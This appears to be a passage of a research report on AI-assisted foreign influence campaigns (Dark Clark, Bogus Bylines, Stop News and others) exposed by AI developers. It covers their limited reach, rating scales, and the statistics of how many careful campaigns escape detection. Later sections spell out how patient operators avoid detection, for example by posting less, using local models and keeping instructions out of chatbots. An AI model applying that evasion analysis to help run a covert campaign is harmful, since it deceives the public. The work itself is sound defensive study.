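The campaigns were completely hidden for less time than the gaps suggest. X had caught many of the Meliorator accounts, Yalike had described Politology's methods, and Western governments had already identified the Social Design Agency. Leaks still offer a partial check on what other investigators missed, because a leaker need not have noticed anything suspicious online.

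A larger organisation usually has more people who can leak and more records for them to take. It can reduce the risk by restricting access to files and paying its staff properly, but it can't easily run projects in dozens of countries without giving people instructions that could leak. The lone operator in Bangladesh had no colleagues and didn't report to a ministry, so a leak from inside was much less likely.

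### Fewer observers and less data

These routes also depend on someone who receives the information and is willing to publish it. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration has dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that warned the public about foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had already closed in December 2024, when its legal mandate expired, and its smaller successor closed in April 2025. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force ended in February 2025.

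American spy agencies still collect information about foreign campaigns, so they could still learn of a case like Meliorator. But because fewer officials are assigned to warn the public, platforms and voters may be less likely to hear about it.

University researchers have lost capacity too. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had analysed many of the networks that platforms removed, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries. Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023, so a search like the one that exposed the fox8 botnet became much more expensive. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers at academic and non-profit institutions, which excludes most newsrooms.

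The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks in the European Union. The Act is little help to someone investigating a campaign in Bangui, where the useful evidence came from invoices, a frightened journalist and a leaked budget. Newsrooms and small non-profits handled most of this evidence, and they took weeks to authenticate the Politology papers alone.

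## How far the exposed campaigns reached

Most of the exposed campaigns had small audiences. According to Dark Reading, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first long report, in May 2024, scored above Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale. That August, OpenAI also gave a Two to Storm-2035, an Iranian campaign that ran fake American news sites for both conservatives and progressives. Nimmo said it had tried to play both sides but didn't seem to get engagement from either, according to Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*.

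Several higher ratings followed in 2026. Anthropic rated eight of its nine September cases, four of them above Category Two. In October, OpenAI reported Dark Clark, the first operation it rated Category Five. It rated Bogus Bylines, the Iranian campaign with seven invented journalists, Category Four for its articles and Category Two for its social media comments, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

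The table's Category 2 rating for the Data Center Bandwagon campaign is an inference. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) doesn't give a category, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 were rated Category 1 and Category 2, and Tech and Tariffs was the one rated Category 1. Anthropic published the September 2026 cases, and OpenAI published the others.

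| Campaign | Exposed | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035 | August 2024 | Two | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts |
| Stop News | October 2024, revised October 2025 | Three, then Two | 172 followers on X; about 255,000 views on YouTube |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | One | Little or no engagement with most posts, all on X |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | Two (inferred) | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
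| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Low Three | Few views per post; generally 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel |
| Kenyan tweets | September 2026 | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| LKM Company | September 2026 | Two | 8,913 articles, most with little observable engagement |
| Malaysian platform | September 2026 | Two | Millions of views on its own dashboard, which Anthropic could not verify |
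| People's Mojahedin network | September 2026 | Two | Its own media and amplifier accounts |
| Iranian state offices | September 2026 | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on the messaging app Eitaa and elsewhere |
| Bangladeshi fake news | September 2026 | Three | Videos on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Emirati campaign | September 2026 | Three | About 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms |
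| Radio Lengo Songo | September 2026 | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, with local news outlets carrying the content |
| Russian state-media desks | September 2026 | Not rated | From about 2,000 views for a Telegram post to copy that went on air |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | October 2026 | Two | Typically single- or double-digit likes, views and replies |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | October 2026 | Four | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
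| Dark Clark | October 2026 | Five | Public comments by politicians in several countries |

These ratings are not fully comparable. OpenAI rated Stop News a Two because it was active on several platforms but did not spread significantly to real communities. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. It also gave the Emirati campaign a Three for running on several platforms, but gave the Malaysian one a Two for much the same reason. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms, so some of Anthropic's Threes might be Twos by OpenAI's standard.

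### Large output, few readers

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon posted their comments and images alongside links to real news stories about electricity prices. They tagged some posts #capacityauction, which few Americans are likely to follow, and others #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centres. Nimmo told CyberScoop that the debate about data centres already existed and that he saw no signs that the campaign had influenced it.

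The Tech and Tariffs campaign did no better, as its X accounts had few or no followers. The same was true of a second group of X accounts, whose supposed owners falsely complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) links the two groups. Accounts from both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. X appears to have suspended all the accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation.

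LKM Company designed its articles to push its fake news sites up the search rankings, but Anthropic found little sign that real people were reading most of them. Even some of the followers of its X accounts were fake personas.

Stop News, the Russian operation that came back after its first exposure, had slightly more success with video. Its YouTube and TikTok channels, on which an AI-generated presenter read the news, had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared or cited them in the media. No post on the operation's tiny main X account had more than four retweets.

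OpenAI first gave Stop News a rating of Three, largely because several UK-based websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently faked the evidence of spread that the scale relies on, by exploiting technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI published its correction a year after the original rating.

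Fish Food comes closest to an experiment on why some posts draw a larger audience than others. The Rybar-linked campaign posted a single batch of generated tweets from different X accounts. Their views ranged from almost none to tens of thousands, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts. The operators didn't assign the tweets at random, so they could have saved the best one for the biggest account. But all the tweets came from one request to one model, so differences in the writing are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

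### Dark Clark

Dark Clark is named after Mia Clark, an invented woman the Russian operators used to run the Social Research Center. The Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026). 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI concluded the operators probably controlled the Center, rather than just monitoring it, because their internal reports discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals.

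The Center's local employees interviewed experts and wrote genuine research, apparently in good faith. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles. But the Category Five rating came from a series of hoaxes, which a much simpler organisation could have carried out.

The best documented hoax began in Peru. The operators claimed to have set up a false email address for Lima's regional education authority and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine, according to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*. The messages suggested featuring Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian independence movement before and during the Second World War. Many Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but he is widely hated in Poland because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles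 and Jews. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event at a school, and a Polish news report followed. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

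The news reports and the politician's comment are public, but the claim that the emails caused the school event comes from the operators. They had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so their claim is weak evidence. Still, it is fairly plausible, because a Peruvian school has little reason to honour Bandera unprompted.

In Ecuador, the operators said they had used another false address to get schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found local news reports that matched this claim, as well as a denial from the education ministry. In March 2026 the operators circulated a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. A TikTok video that became popular that month falsely accused Ecuador's government of using front companies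 to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Business Today mentions other misleading material about Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama.

During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of an employee of the state water company. The speaker warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government officially denied this.

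An official denial is harder to interpret than a politician's endorsement. It suggests that the rumour had spread far enough to worry someone, and it may spread the rumour further, but officials are also telling people that the story is false. The Polish politician, by contrast, treated the Peruvian story as a reason for action. Dark Clark's Category Five rating therefore doesn't mean that politicians in several countries believed its stories.

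The operators used AI to generate some fake material, but this was a small part of their work. OpenAI thought both October operations resembled sophisticated campaigns from before generative AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that this shortcut had helped get them caught.

Fact-checkers and ministries had already recognised some of the fakes, but it would have been hard to connect a school event in Lima with a water rumour in La Paz without the operators' reports on both. The operators could have written those reports by hand or with an open-weight model. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's most far-reaching case therefore depends on a mistake they could have avoided.

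### Bogus Bylines

The operators of Bogus Bylines relied on other publications for an audience. They prompted ChatGPT in Persian, gave it drafts in English and asked it to check them against a publication's submission requirements. Once they had approved the edits, they asked it for an email pitching the article to the editor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*.

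Between July 2025 and October 2026 they placed about six articles a month. That count includes republished pieces, so they probably wrote fewer than 100 different texts. The Straits Times reported that the articles became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. One was headlined "The Iran War and the Collapse of Western Moral Credibility".

Some of the outlets were easy to publish in. Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, lets anyone post in its community section without prior review, so an article there doesn't show that an editor was fooled. The Middle East Monitor in London is a more serious case. NBC News found at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors, according to KJZZ.

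Another article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a local American newspaper, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had worked with the newspaper for years. The publisher told The Washington Post that he had not checked the writer's identity because he relied on that relationship. The operators therefore had to deceive only PeaceVoice to gain the newspaper's trust.

Nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* reported that the Middle East Monitor has nearly two million Facebook followers, but most followers see only a fraction of what a page posts. Some outlets also promoted the articles on their own accounts. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reported that CNN judged none of the publications to be a major mainstream news organisation. The Category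 Four rating is therefore better evidence that the operators got past editors than that they reached a mass audience.

The operators did much worse when they had to find readers themselves. They asked ChatGPT for comments that sounded like people reacting to the news, but many of the likes and replies came from the campaign's own accounts, according to CNA.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported a Chinese case with a similar contrast. One actor used ChatGPT to write comments against the dissident Cai Xia and Spanish-language articles denigrating the United States. The comments attracted little engagement, but OpenAI found that mainstream news outlets in Latin America had published the articles. The same people used the same tool for both, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain why the articles did better.

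OpenAI could not establish who ran Bogus Bylines. It thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire, and the evidence doesn't show that the Iranian government directed it.

After the exposure, the Middle East Monitor took the articles down and PeaceVoice tightened its policy on AI. A policy on AI may not help much, because many honest freelancers use ChatGPT to polish their drafts. The deception was about who the authors were, so an editor who had insisted on verifying their identities would have had a better chance of noticing it.

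### The Russian state-media desks

Four users whom Anthropic banned had access to large existing audiences because their work went to Russian state media. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for its Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made them seem independently confirmed. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, the same user amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu.

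A contractor used Claude to write articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and also fed the material to a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, partly from material supplied by the Russian foreign intelligence service and defence ministry. Anthropic confirmed that at least some of what the employee produced went on air.

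There is little evidence of reach even here. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output had 2,090 views, and there are no viewing figures for the broadcasts. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

RT and Sputnik also built their audiences before these users adopted Claude, so their reach isn't evidence of what AI can do for a new campaign. Claude let each member of staff produce more. The outlets are openly Russian, but the users concealed where particular claims came from and who ran some of the channels that repeated them. Radio Lengo Songo's Category Four rating likewise depended on an established broadcaster.

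### Why the audiences were small

AI developers sometimes say a campaign's audience was small because they caught it early. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's network before it could build a real audience. This may be true, although the network's 8,913 articles had already given it many chances to find readers. Early disruption is a poor explanation for Stop News, which OpenAI first exposed in October 2024 and which still had only 172 followers on X in August 2025. The Burke Institute's official accounts also had few subscribers, even though it had registered its website 18 months before OpenAI exposed it.

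If a campaign reached few people because it was disrupted early, its small audience doesn't show that it would have failed. A competent operator who isn't noticed early has time that LKM did not have.

Another explanation is that some operators had little reason to care about readers. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, the firm behind Doppelgänger, set quotas for cartoons, memes and comments. If a client counts posts, a contractor can satisfy the client without persuading anyone. The Malaysian platform even let its users choose how many artificial views a politician should receive.

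Most contracts are secret, so it is hard to know how many campaigns bad incentives explain. The explanation would not apply to a competent operator whose client checked for real readers, or to one who personally wanted the campaign to succeed. Bad incentives also don't guarantee failure. Dark Clark's operators exaggerated their achievements to their superiors and still provoked public comments from politicians.

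Weak content is a less convincing explanation for the campaigns' low reach than it was in 2023. Some campaigns had flaws that a competent operator would fix. CyberScoop described some images from Chinese campaigns as clunky and their messages as too direct. A Stop News video had a grammatical error in a French caption, although ChatGPT had translated the script correctly.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But people in an experiment have already agreed to take part, whereas a fake account must first get someone's attention.

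Better writing does help when an editor decides what gets published. Linvill told NPR that AI had given the Iranian operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which he thought a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago. Good content may therefore matter most for reaching someone else's audience.

The explanation for limited reach that fits the most cases is that the campaigns had no audience of their own. It fits Fish Food, where similar tweets did well or badly depending on which account posted them, and the two campaigns whose articles did much better than their comments. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content by radio, satellite and television.

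Of these explanations, only the lack of an existing audience would clearly still hold for a competent operator, because a new account has no followers however well its owner writes. The operator can build a following slowly, buy accounts that already have one, or persuade someone with an audience to publish the material. Each option takes time, costs money or involves an outsider who might ask questions. Bogus Bylines shows that reaching an audience can take fairly few resources, though. Its operators needed seven invented journalists, some supporting profiles and a steady supply of drafts and emails.

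### What the Breakout Scale misses

The Breakout Scale measures visible spread, which may have little to do with whether people changed their minds. People share posts to mock them, and artificial accounts add views. A rumour about the water supply could also lead a family to store water without anyone posting about it.

The operators' own figures can't fill this gap, because operators take credit for other people's work and manipulate the numbers. In internal reports, the operators of Bogus Bylines calculated their social media impact deceptively, possibly to make themselves look more effective. The Malaysian dashboard counted views and likes that the company's own accounts were meant to produce.

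A single rating is also a poor guide to the rest of a campaign. Dark Clark scored Five because of a few hoaxes, but its research centre may have had very few readers. The centre could still have helped the operators if it gave them access to experts or made a later story more believable.

The scale works worst for campaigns aimed at a few people. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. The operators then used a clone of his account to talk about politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. They sent a fabricated headline to more than 30 people at once. A false message that seems to come from a trusted activist may matter far more to someone inside Iran than a popular video does, but the operation as a whole was rated only a Two.

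The Emirati campaign, with its testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, also aimed at a small audience. Anthropic said a rating above Three would require evidence of broad public attention or policy impact, which it could not confirm. If a campaign like this persuades a few officials in private, outsiders may never see that evidence. A successful campaign aimed at a small, well-chosen audience can therefore get the same low rating as a failed campaign aimed at a large one.

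## What caught campaigns can show about uncaught ones

Most exposed campaigns had small audiences, and many of their operators were careless. Most campaigns may be like that, but if careful operators usually escape notice, the exposed cases would look much the same however many careful campaigns were running. How much the exposed cases show about the rest depends on what made investigators look at them.

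### Leads and attribution in 24 cases

The table covers all nine campaigns from Anthropic's September 2026 report, twelve that OpenAI reported and three that other investigators exposed. For each, it gives the lead and the main published evidence of who was responsible. One campaign, Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina.

"Mistake" means an avoidable mistake, "trace" means an operating trace, and "outside" means information the investigators got from someone else. The companies don't sort their cases this way, so the labels are an interpretation of the published accounts.

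| Campaign | Lead | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | Outside: tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Outside: the same group's reporting |
| Kenyan tweets | Outside: tip from OpenAI | Operator not identified |
| LKM Company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Malaysian platform | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russian state-media desks | Unclear | Trace: text matched what the outlets published |
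| Iranian state offices | Unclear | Mistake: users named their institutions |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Unclear | Unclear |
| People's Mojahedin network | Unclear | Trace: shared playbook and the movement's own media |
| Emirati campaign | Unclear | Mistake: a file named senior officials |
| Storm-2035 | Outside: report by Microsoft | Outside: Microsoft's attribution |
| Sneer Review | Trace: comments generated in bulk | Mistake: internal documents |
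| High Five (Comm&Sense) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trolling Stone | Unclear | Mistake: staff instructions pasted into ChatGPT |
| No Bell | Outside: lead from Meta | Mistake: a manager's instructions in Russian |
| Fish Food | Unclear | Trace: text appeared on Rybar's own channels |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Unclear | Mistake: status reports |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Unclear | Mistake: work reports |
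| Tech and Tariffs | Unclear | Mistake: work reports and risk assessments |
| International Burke Institute | Trace: AI-generated social media posts | Mistake: summaries in Russian, translation errors |
| Dark Clark | Unclear | Mistake: internal reports |
| Bogus Bylines | Unclear | Mistake: location labels that showed Iran |
| fox8 | Mistake: published refusals | Operator not identified |
| PRISONBREAK | Outside: 37 accounts found at Clemson University | Trace: video posted during the air strike |
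| Meliorator | Outside: unnamed US agency | Outside: records obtained through court orders |

In 11 of the 24 cases, the main evidence of who was responsible came from an avoidable mistake, though that evidence often pointed only to a country. A mistake clearly started the investigation in only one case, fox8. Operating traces started two investigations, and outside information started six. It is unclear what started the other 15, so mistakes could have started anywhere from one to 16 of the investigations.

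Some rows could have a different label. Anthropic connected the Emirati campaign to government officials partly through evidence it did not describe. The operators of Bogus Bylines could have hidden their locations with a VPN, but they would have needed it every time they used any persona, so one could call their exposed locations an operating trace. Relabeling a few rows would not change the main pattern, which is that the reports often show a mistake helping with attribution but seldom show one causing detection.

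People easily confuse these two roles. In an NPR story that KJZZ republished, Darren Linvill said that the Dark Clark operators' use of AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". This could mean that the operators' internal reports drew OpenAI's attention, or that OpenAI was already looking and used the reports to understand what it had found. If the reports drew its attention, the case would be reassuring only about OpenAI's chances against operators who write such reports.

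Anthropic credits seven of its nine cases to its own work but mostly doesn't say what triggered that work. It has a good reason not to, since an operator who knew the trigger could avoid it. But the trigger would also be the best evidence of whether a careful operator would have escaped detection.

A few statements indicate roughly what triggers detection. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model. Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* described a team at OpenAI that examined prompts its software had flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the 2026 midterms. An operator who avoided every mistake would still have to ask for the false material, so a system like this might catch a careful campaign. It would be less likely to catch someone who asked for ordinary-looking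 comments about a real news story, as Data Center Bandwagon did.

The six outside leads are also hard to interpret, because a tip doesn't show how whoever sent it found the campaign. Meta must have noticed something about No Bell before it told OpenAI, and OpenAI does not say what. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), tips also led to the detection of two hacking groups, SweetSpecter and CyberAv3ngers.

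### How cases reach the public

AI developers choose which cases to publish. OpenAI describes the cases in the same report as a "sample of case studies" that illustrates the variety of what it had disrupted. A sample chosen for variety overrepresents unusual campaigns, so it does not reliably show what proportion of operators were careless, even among those OpenAI caught.

Companies may prefer to publish cases with plenty of documents. A user who pastes in the boss's instructions gives investigators a clear account of the operation, but a group of accounts with a slightly odd posting pattern might leave them unsure whether they had found a campaign. If the uncertain cases stay unpublished, operators' mistakes will appear in a larger share of published cases than of the cases in the companies' own files.

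GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found it "amusing" that OpenAI worried publicly about misuse while continuing to release the technology rapidly. Whether or not he is right, a company benefits from publishing its successes and has little reason to announce that it missed a campaign for two years.

Past catches also influence which campaigns are caught later. Anthropic builds detections around banned operators' behaviour, which makes it more likely to find campaigns that resemble those it already knows. OpenAI could compare Dark Clark's research centre with a 2020 operation, linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. Investigators would have no such precedent for a new method.

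This is selection bias, which arises when the way people collect cases makes them unrepresentative. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful campaigns are running, and investigators catch half of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. They would expose 50 careless campaigns and two careful ones, so about 96% of the exposed campaigns would be careless, compared with half of all campaigns.

Operators also change their habits, so a catch rate from 2024 might not apply in 2026. By February 2026, OpenAI was finding published articles from which someone had removed the em-dashes. In one No Bell article on a Ghanaian website, the operator took this precaution clumsily and left the text garbled.

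### Number and catch rate

If investigators expose no careful campaigns in a particular year, that alone doesn't show how many there were, because the expected number of catches is the number of campaigns multiplied by the catch rate. Ten careful campaigns with a catch rate of 5% give an expected 0.5 catches, and so do 100 campaigns with a catch rate of 0.5%.

| Careful campaigns | Catch rate | Expected catches | Chance of catching none |
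|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% |

An investigator who caught no careful campaigns would have almost no basis for choosing between these rows, and catching one would help little. People who think careful campaigns are rare and people who think they are widespread can therefore read the same reports without having to change their minds.

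Trends in the number of exposed campaigns have the same problem. If companies expose twice as many campaigns this year as last year, there may be twice as many campaigns, or the companies may have hired more investigators. OpenAI said in 2024 that its AI tools had cut some steps of an analysis from days to minutes. Faster analysis alone could raise the number of published cases even if the number of campaigns stayed the same.

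To separate the two quantities, researchers need independent information about one of them. They could try to estimate the number of campaigns from how often different investigators find the same ones.

### Two observers and their overlap

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If a large share of the second sample carries marks, they probably caught a large share of the lake's fish the first time.

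The same arithmetic works for campaigns and two observers. Suppose one observer finds 30 campaigns, another finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second observer has found 12 of the first observer's 30 campaigns, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all campaigns, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. In general, if the observers find n₁ and n₂ campaigns and m of them overlap, the estimate is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

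Together the observers have found 38 different campaigns, so the estimate implies that both missed 12.

The method assumes that observers work independently, but investigators often don't. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed fake American news sites run by the Iranian campaign Storm-2035. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts, then shared its findings. Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the campaign was linked to a 2021 Iranian operation that targeted Scotland. It would be wrong to count the three companies' findings as independent discoveries.

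Tips between observers increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Suppose that in the example the second observer found six of the 12 shared campaigns only because the first observer told it about them. Without those tips, it would have found 14 campaigns, six of them shared, and the estimate would rise to 30 × 14 / 6 = 70.

Specialisation has the opposite effect, because OpenAI cannot see a campaign that uses only Claude and Anthropic cannot see one that uses only ChatGPT. Even if each company caught nearly everything on its own service, the two might share very few cases, and the formula would then greatly overestimate the total.

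The observers also have to agree on what counts as the same campaign. An X account in Tech and Tariffs posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine–emdash Line", had shared. OpenAI decided that this was not enough to connect the two operations. If different observers had found them, counting them as one campaign would add a case to the overlap, and when the overlap is only a handful of cases, one more can change the estimate a lot.

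Campaigns that neither observer can see are a more serious problem than any of these. If the example also included 200 careful campaigns, all run with local models and well-separated accounts, and both observers missed every one, the counts would still be 30, 20 and 12. The estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 250.

This can happen even when the campaigns are sometimes detected. Suppose there are 40 careless campaigns and 200 careful ones. One observer catches 70% of the careless campaigns and the other catches 50%, while each catches 1% of the careful ones. On average the observers would find 30 and 22 campaigns, with about 14 in common. The formula would give a total of about 47, when there are 240. Capture-recapture can estimate how many more campaigns of the familiar kind exist, but it reveals little about a kind that nearly always escapes detection.

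### A list from the inside

An insider's list of campaigns could help, because an insider can list campaigns whether or not outsiders have found them. Researchers could then check how many had already been exposed. The status reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement pasted into ChatGPT come fairly close to such a list.

Investigators had already noticed several of the activities that OpenAI could match to public evidence. These included the website about dissidents, the rumour of Jie Lijian's death, and earlier campaigns against the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". Other sources had publicly tied Chinese security forces to the earlier campaigns.

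OpenAI could match only activities that had left public evidence, and outsiders were also most likely to notice those, so this seemingly high catch rate may not hold for other activities. Many of the tactics in the reports, such as pressure on dissidents' families, would leave nothing for a researcher to find online.

Even the public activity was difficult to connect to the operation without the reports. On 19 November 2025, one X account posted five tweets with the campaign's hashtag against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Its only earlier activity was nine replies to Teacher Li over a few days in January. A reader would have needed unusual luck to notice that an account with so little history belonged to a large police operation.

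Such lists also come from organisations that failed to protect their documents, so a catch rate calculated from them would probably be too high for organisations that keep their secrets better.

### How far patience protects a campaign

Careful operators can also protect themselves by publishing less. To see how much difference this could make, suppose that every post has the same small chance p of exposing the campaign, independently of the others. The chance that the campaign survives n posts is then

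S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Nobody has measured p, but a value of 1 in 10,000 illustrates the effect.

| Posts | Chance that the campaign is still undetected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

An operator who publishes five posts a day would reach 2,000 posts after 400 days, probably without being detected. The instructions for Trolling Stone required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Fifty accounts following that rule would produce 100,000 posts in 100 days and would almost certainly be detected.

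An estimate of p based only on exposed campaigns can easily be too high, because it leaves out posts by undetected campaigns. Suppose investigators have exposed ten campaigns after 10,000 posts each. Counting only those campaigns gives ten exposures in 100,000 posts, or 1 in 10,000. But if another 40 campaigns have also published 10,000 posts each and remain undetected, the correct estimate is ten exposures in 500,000 posts, or 1 in 50,000.

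The assumption that posts are independent is also unrealistic, partly because investigators compare posts with one another, which makes the 5,000th post riskier than the fifth. If each pair of posts had a small chance of exposing the campaign, the risk would grow roughly with the square of the number of posts. Keeping the number of posts low would then help a campaign more than the simple model implies. A campaign with an 82% chance of surviving 2,000 posts would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000, compared with 37% in the simple model.

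The simple model also leaves out differences between operators. Suppose that nine operators in ten face a 1 in 10,000 risk of being caught per post, while the tenth avoids mistakes so well that the risk is 1 in 1,000,000. After 100,000 posts, almost all of the ordinary campaigns would be gone, but about 90% of the careful ones would survive. Those survivors would make up 9% of all the original campaigns, whereas less than 0.01% would survive if every operator faced the higher risk. Detection methods that catch almost every average operator can therefore still miss most of the best ones.

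Some risks depend on time instead of the number of posts. A badly paid employee might leak documents even in a week when the campaign publishes nothing. Suppose a campaign of 2,000 posts faces a 10% chance of a leak each year, in addition to the risk from the posts themselves. At five posts a day, it has a 73% chance of finishing undetected. At one post a day, it takes five and a half years, and the chance falls to 46%. Posting slowly helps a lone operator most, because there is nobody else to leak.

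Finally, a post that reaches more critical readers carries more risk. No Bell placed articles in African news outlets under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles. Each one gave an editor or reader a chance to look him up, so the risk was higher than the simple model would give for 53 posts, which is almost none. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university library or a Norwegian research database. It also found the photograph presented as his on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

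Some operators would accept that risk because a few well-placed articles can have as much influence as thousands of comments. Patience is a serious disadvantage for a campaign that relies on volume, but much less of one if the operator can get someone else's audience to read each piece.

### The case for reassurance

One reassuring argument is that a campaign large enough to matter would already have been discovered. Ben Nimmo made part of this argument in 2020, observing that stories spreading across several platforms tend to attract reporters. AI developers similarly argue that they can often stop a campaign while its operators are still preparing it.

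In 2024 the Israeli firm Stoic began generating comments about the Indian elections, and OpenAI stopped this within 24 hours. The quick response would be less surprising if OpenAI was already watching Stoic when the comments began, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was. Another operation, A2Z, focused mainly on Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also commented on European politics. After OpenAI blocked A2Z, the social media accounts the company had identified stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France.

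Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar in Singapore, said in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* that most small operations would probably fail to reach an audience. If he is right, many undetected campaigns may be no more successful than the detected ones.

If governments had secretly run many hugely successful campaigns, somebody would probably have leaked evidence of at least one by now. Suppose each successful campaign had a 20% chance of having leaked so far. The chance that none had leaked would be 11% if there were ten campaigns, but 51% if there were three. The lack of such a leak is therefore decent evidence against a large number of hidden successes, but weak evidence against two or three. It is also weaker evidence against hidden successes by small teams.

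A small campaign can reach a large audience, which weakens the reassuring view because that view assumes a large audience is a sign of a large campaign. In Fish Food's batch of AI-generated tweets, the most successful one had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. An operator who controls one popular account can reach many people with a single post, leaving an algorithm very little to compare.

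OpenAI rated both No Bell and Trolling Stone at the low end of Category Four because news outlets had published their articles. The two operations' Facebook pages attracted few followers, so their social media activity was a poor indication of how far their material had spread.

A campaign can also leave traces without being stopped. Many of the comments from the Russian operation Doppelgänger prompted other users to complain about "Russian bots", according to SC Media's 2024 article *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*. The operation was still posting in October 2026. The reassuring argument is strongest if noticing a campaign reliably leads somebody to investigate it and cut off its access.

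### The case for scepticism

Sceptics think the known cases are mostly the campaigns that were easiest to catch. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in 2024 against reading too much into OpenAI's first long report, partly because nobody knew which operations remained undiscovered. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, cautiously describes threat reports as offering a "glimpse".

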